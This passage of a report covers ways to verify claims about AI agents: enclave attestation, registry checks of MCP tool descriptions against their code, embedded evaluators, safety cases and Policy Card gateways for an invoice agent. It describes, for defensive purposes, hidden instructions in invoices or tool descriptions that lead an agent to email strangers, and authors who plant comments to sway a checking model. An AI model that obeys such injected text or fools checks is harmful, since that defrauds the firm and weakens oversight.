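An enclave could run the whole invoice agent with copies of its tools, rather than only its language model, but evaluators would then have more software to inspect. The vendor must also use the tested version after the evaluation. Schnabl and colleagues' design addresses this by giving the user evidence with each reply that the audited model produced it. These checks fail if an attacker extracts the chip's signing key, which researchers have done with earlier enclaves.

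Claims about open models are simpler to check because anyone can rerun the test. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, suggests tying each claimed score to a dataset version, the exact version of the test script and a hash of the run. Its author guesses that a first card would take 4 to 10 hours, which is far less work than building a proof system.

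### Comparing code with descriptions before listing a tool

A registry could refuse to list a tool until software has compared its description with its code. DCIChecker, the program that found a mismatch in about one MCP tool in nine, could do this for open-source tools. Given the earlier estimates of its error rates, screening the 17,030 tools in that study would cut the share of listed tools with a mismatch from about 13% to 2.5%. It would also reject roughly 80 tools whose descriptions match their code, so authors would need a way to appeal.

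These estimates are based on authors who weren't trying to fool the checker. Once a listing depended on the result, a dishonest author could submit small variations until one passed, or add code comments meant to influence the checker's language model. The registry could limit repeated submissions and remove comments before showing the code to the model.

A tool can also change after it passes. The registry should record a hash of the code it checked, and clients should refuse any version with a different hash. This works well for a tool that runs on the firm's own computers. If the tool runs on the vendor's server, the vendor would have to show the registry its code and run that code in an enclave, so that clients could confirm the server was using the same version. A vendor that wants to keep its code secret from the registry can't pass this check, and the registry should label its tool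 "unchecked" instead of giving it the same badge as checked tools.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can ask questions that a developer would prefer to leave out of its description, but they need enough access to discover what is missing. Someone inside the company might find an unreported test failure, or a powerful internal model with no public model card.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). The pledges were less than a month old in early October, so it's too soon to judge them by results.

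The value of embedded evaluators will depend on the terms they work under. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, whereas an embedded evaluator might have been there in late June, when the first alert about the agents' message board came in. That would have helped only if the evaluator could see security alerts and report to someone who could stop the tests. The company also shouldn't be able to remove an evaluator for reaching an unwelcome conclusion or decide which findings the public may read.

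Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge, but companies can release new models between audits. OpenAI, for example, published the system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures than to certifying every model. Neither the pledges nor an audit of a large laboratory would show the finance manager how a small vendor has connected its invoice agent to her mailbox.

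### Connecting the evidence with a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It links each piece of evidence to the conclusion and makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can find any step that fails.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues and published by the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a hypothetical developer could show that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. Testers first estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then puts this estimate into a model of how much the extra effort would discourage misuse. While the assistant is in use, the developer keeps updating the estimate so it can respond quickly if the risk rises. The developer can then make an argument about risk in the world, rather than only report the share of requests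 the model refused.

The claim about hidden instructions in the invoice agent's description, discussed earlier, could be part of such an argument. The vendor's two testers succeeded three times in 80 hours, or about once every 27 hours. If most fraudsters would give up long before that, the risk might be acceptable. But this assumes that fraudsters are no better than the testers and that nobody shares a successful trick. Once someone posts an attack that takes ten minutes, the argument fails, even though the record of the 80-hour test is still accurate.

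The hardest number to support is probably the share of attackers who give up. Testers can measure their own effort, but they can't easily observe criminals who never tried. A good safety case would show how the conclusion changes if the estimate of that share is wrong. Clymer and colleagues demonstrate their method on an invented developer, so their example isn't evidence that any real assistant is safe.

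### Turning a declaration into a limit

If the vendor declares that the invoice agent emails only listed customers, the finance manager's firm can enforce this without trusting the vendor. The firm operates the mailbox, so its staff can set the mail server to block every message from the agent to any other address. If the declaration is true, the block won't affect the agent's work. The firm controls this block, unlike the address check in the vendor's mail tool, but it too fails if the agent can send mail another way or edit the list. It also can't stop the vendor's servers from passing on data they already received.

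Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a machine-readable format for such limits. Each rule states who is acting, what they are trying to do, to what, and under which condition. Its effect must be `allow`, `deny` or `require_escalation`, which means that a person has to decide. The rule for the mailbox could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "AR-MAIL-DENY-UNLISTED",
  "subject": "agent",
  "action": "send_email",
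  "resource": "payment_reminder",
  "condition": "recipient_on_customer_list == false",
  "effect": "deny"
}
```

Other sections of a Policy Card cover the jurisdiction, time-limited exceptions, the events to log, and failures serious enough to trigger an immediate review. A validator checks the card's structure and some of its logic, for example that an expiry date doesn't come before the start date.

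The format allows two kinds of enforcement, which give very different protection. A separate program, called a gateway, can check each action before it happens, or the agent can read the card and check itself. For security the buyer needs the gateway, because a language model that reads "do not email strangers" may still follow an instruction to email one that is hidden in an invoice. The gateway also has to get its facts from a reliable source. If the agent itself reports whether a recipient is on the list, the check still depends on the agent's self-description.

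Mavračić's most detailed example is an agent that makes bank payments. These are simplified versions of the three rules shown:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | Identity check passed, risk score below 0.70, trusted device, no sanctions match, a payee the customer has paid before, and an amount of at most 2,000 |
| Ask a person | Risk score of 0.70 or more, untrusted device, location mismatch, possible sanctions match, or a new payee and an amount of at least 1,000 |
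| Deny | Identity check failed, confirmed sanctions match, suspected money-laundering account, or signs of tampering |

A low-risk payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee matches none of these rules. A payment of 500 with a location mismatch can match both "allow" and "ask a person". Mavračić shows only a selection of the rules, so the full card may cover these cases. But they show why a gateway needs a default, preferably refusal, and an order of priority in which `deny` overrides everything else. Mavračić's list of validation checks doesn't include a search for gaps or conflicts between rules, so a card can be valid and still leave the gateway without a clear answer.

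The evidence for Policy Cards so far is a set of worked examples in banking, medical triage and military planning, which show that one schema can hold rules from very different fields. The examples don't measure how often a gateway would stop a forbidden action, how many legitimate actions it would block, or whether staff would approve escalated requests without reading them. A trial could answer these questions by giving the invoice agent several hundred attacks mixed with ordinary invoices, and comparing the results with and without the gateway.

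### Which claims software can enforce

Software can enforce a claim if it can recognise a violation and stop it in time. Many useful claims about the invoice agent meet this condition, at least partly.

| Claim | Can the buyer's software enforce it? |
|---|---|
| "Emails only listed customers" | Yes, at the mail server |
| "Sends at most one reminder a week per customer" | Yes, by counting messages |
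| "Never changes the accounts" | Yes, by giving the agent read-only access |
| "A person approves every email" | Yes, though software can't make the person read it |
| "Never discloses account details" | Partly, by searching outgoing mail for account numbers, but rewording or encoding could evade the search |
| "Deletes invoices after a week" | No, if the vendor holds the copies |
| "Is not deceptive" | No |

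Deception is hard to check for because it depends not just on the words but also on what the agent's information supports and what the reader will conclude. "Your payment is 30 days late" can be honest in one email and deceptive in another. Even a true sentence can mislead, for example if a reminder gives the full debt but leaves out that the customer has disputed it. No list of forbidden phrases covers all such cases, and a language model that judged each email would also make mistakes.

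The firm can still enforce narrower claims that rule out some kinds of deception. A program could compare the amount and due date in every email with the accounts, and hold any message that doesn't match. Staff could also write three approved templates and let the agent fill in only the name, invoice number, amount and date. This would prevent the agent from inventing a threat of court action. But it also couldn't sensibly answer a customer who says the goods never arrived, so staff would have to reply.
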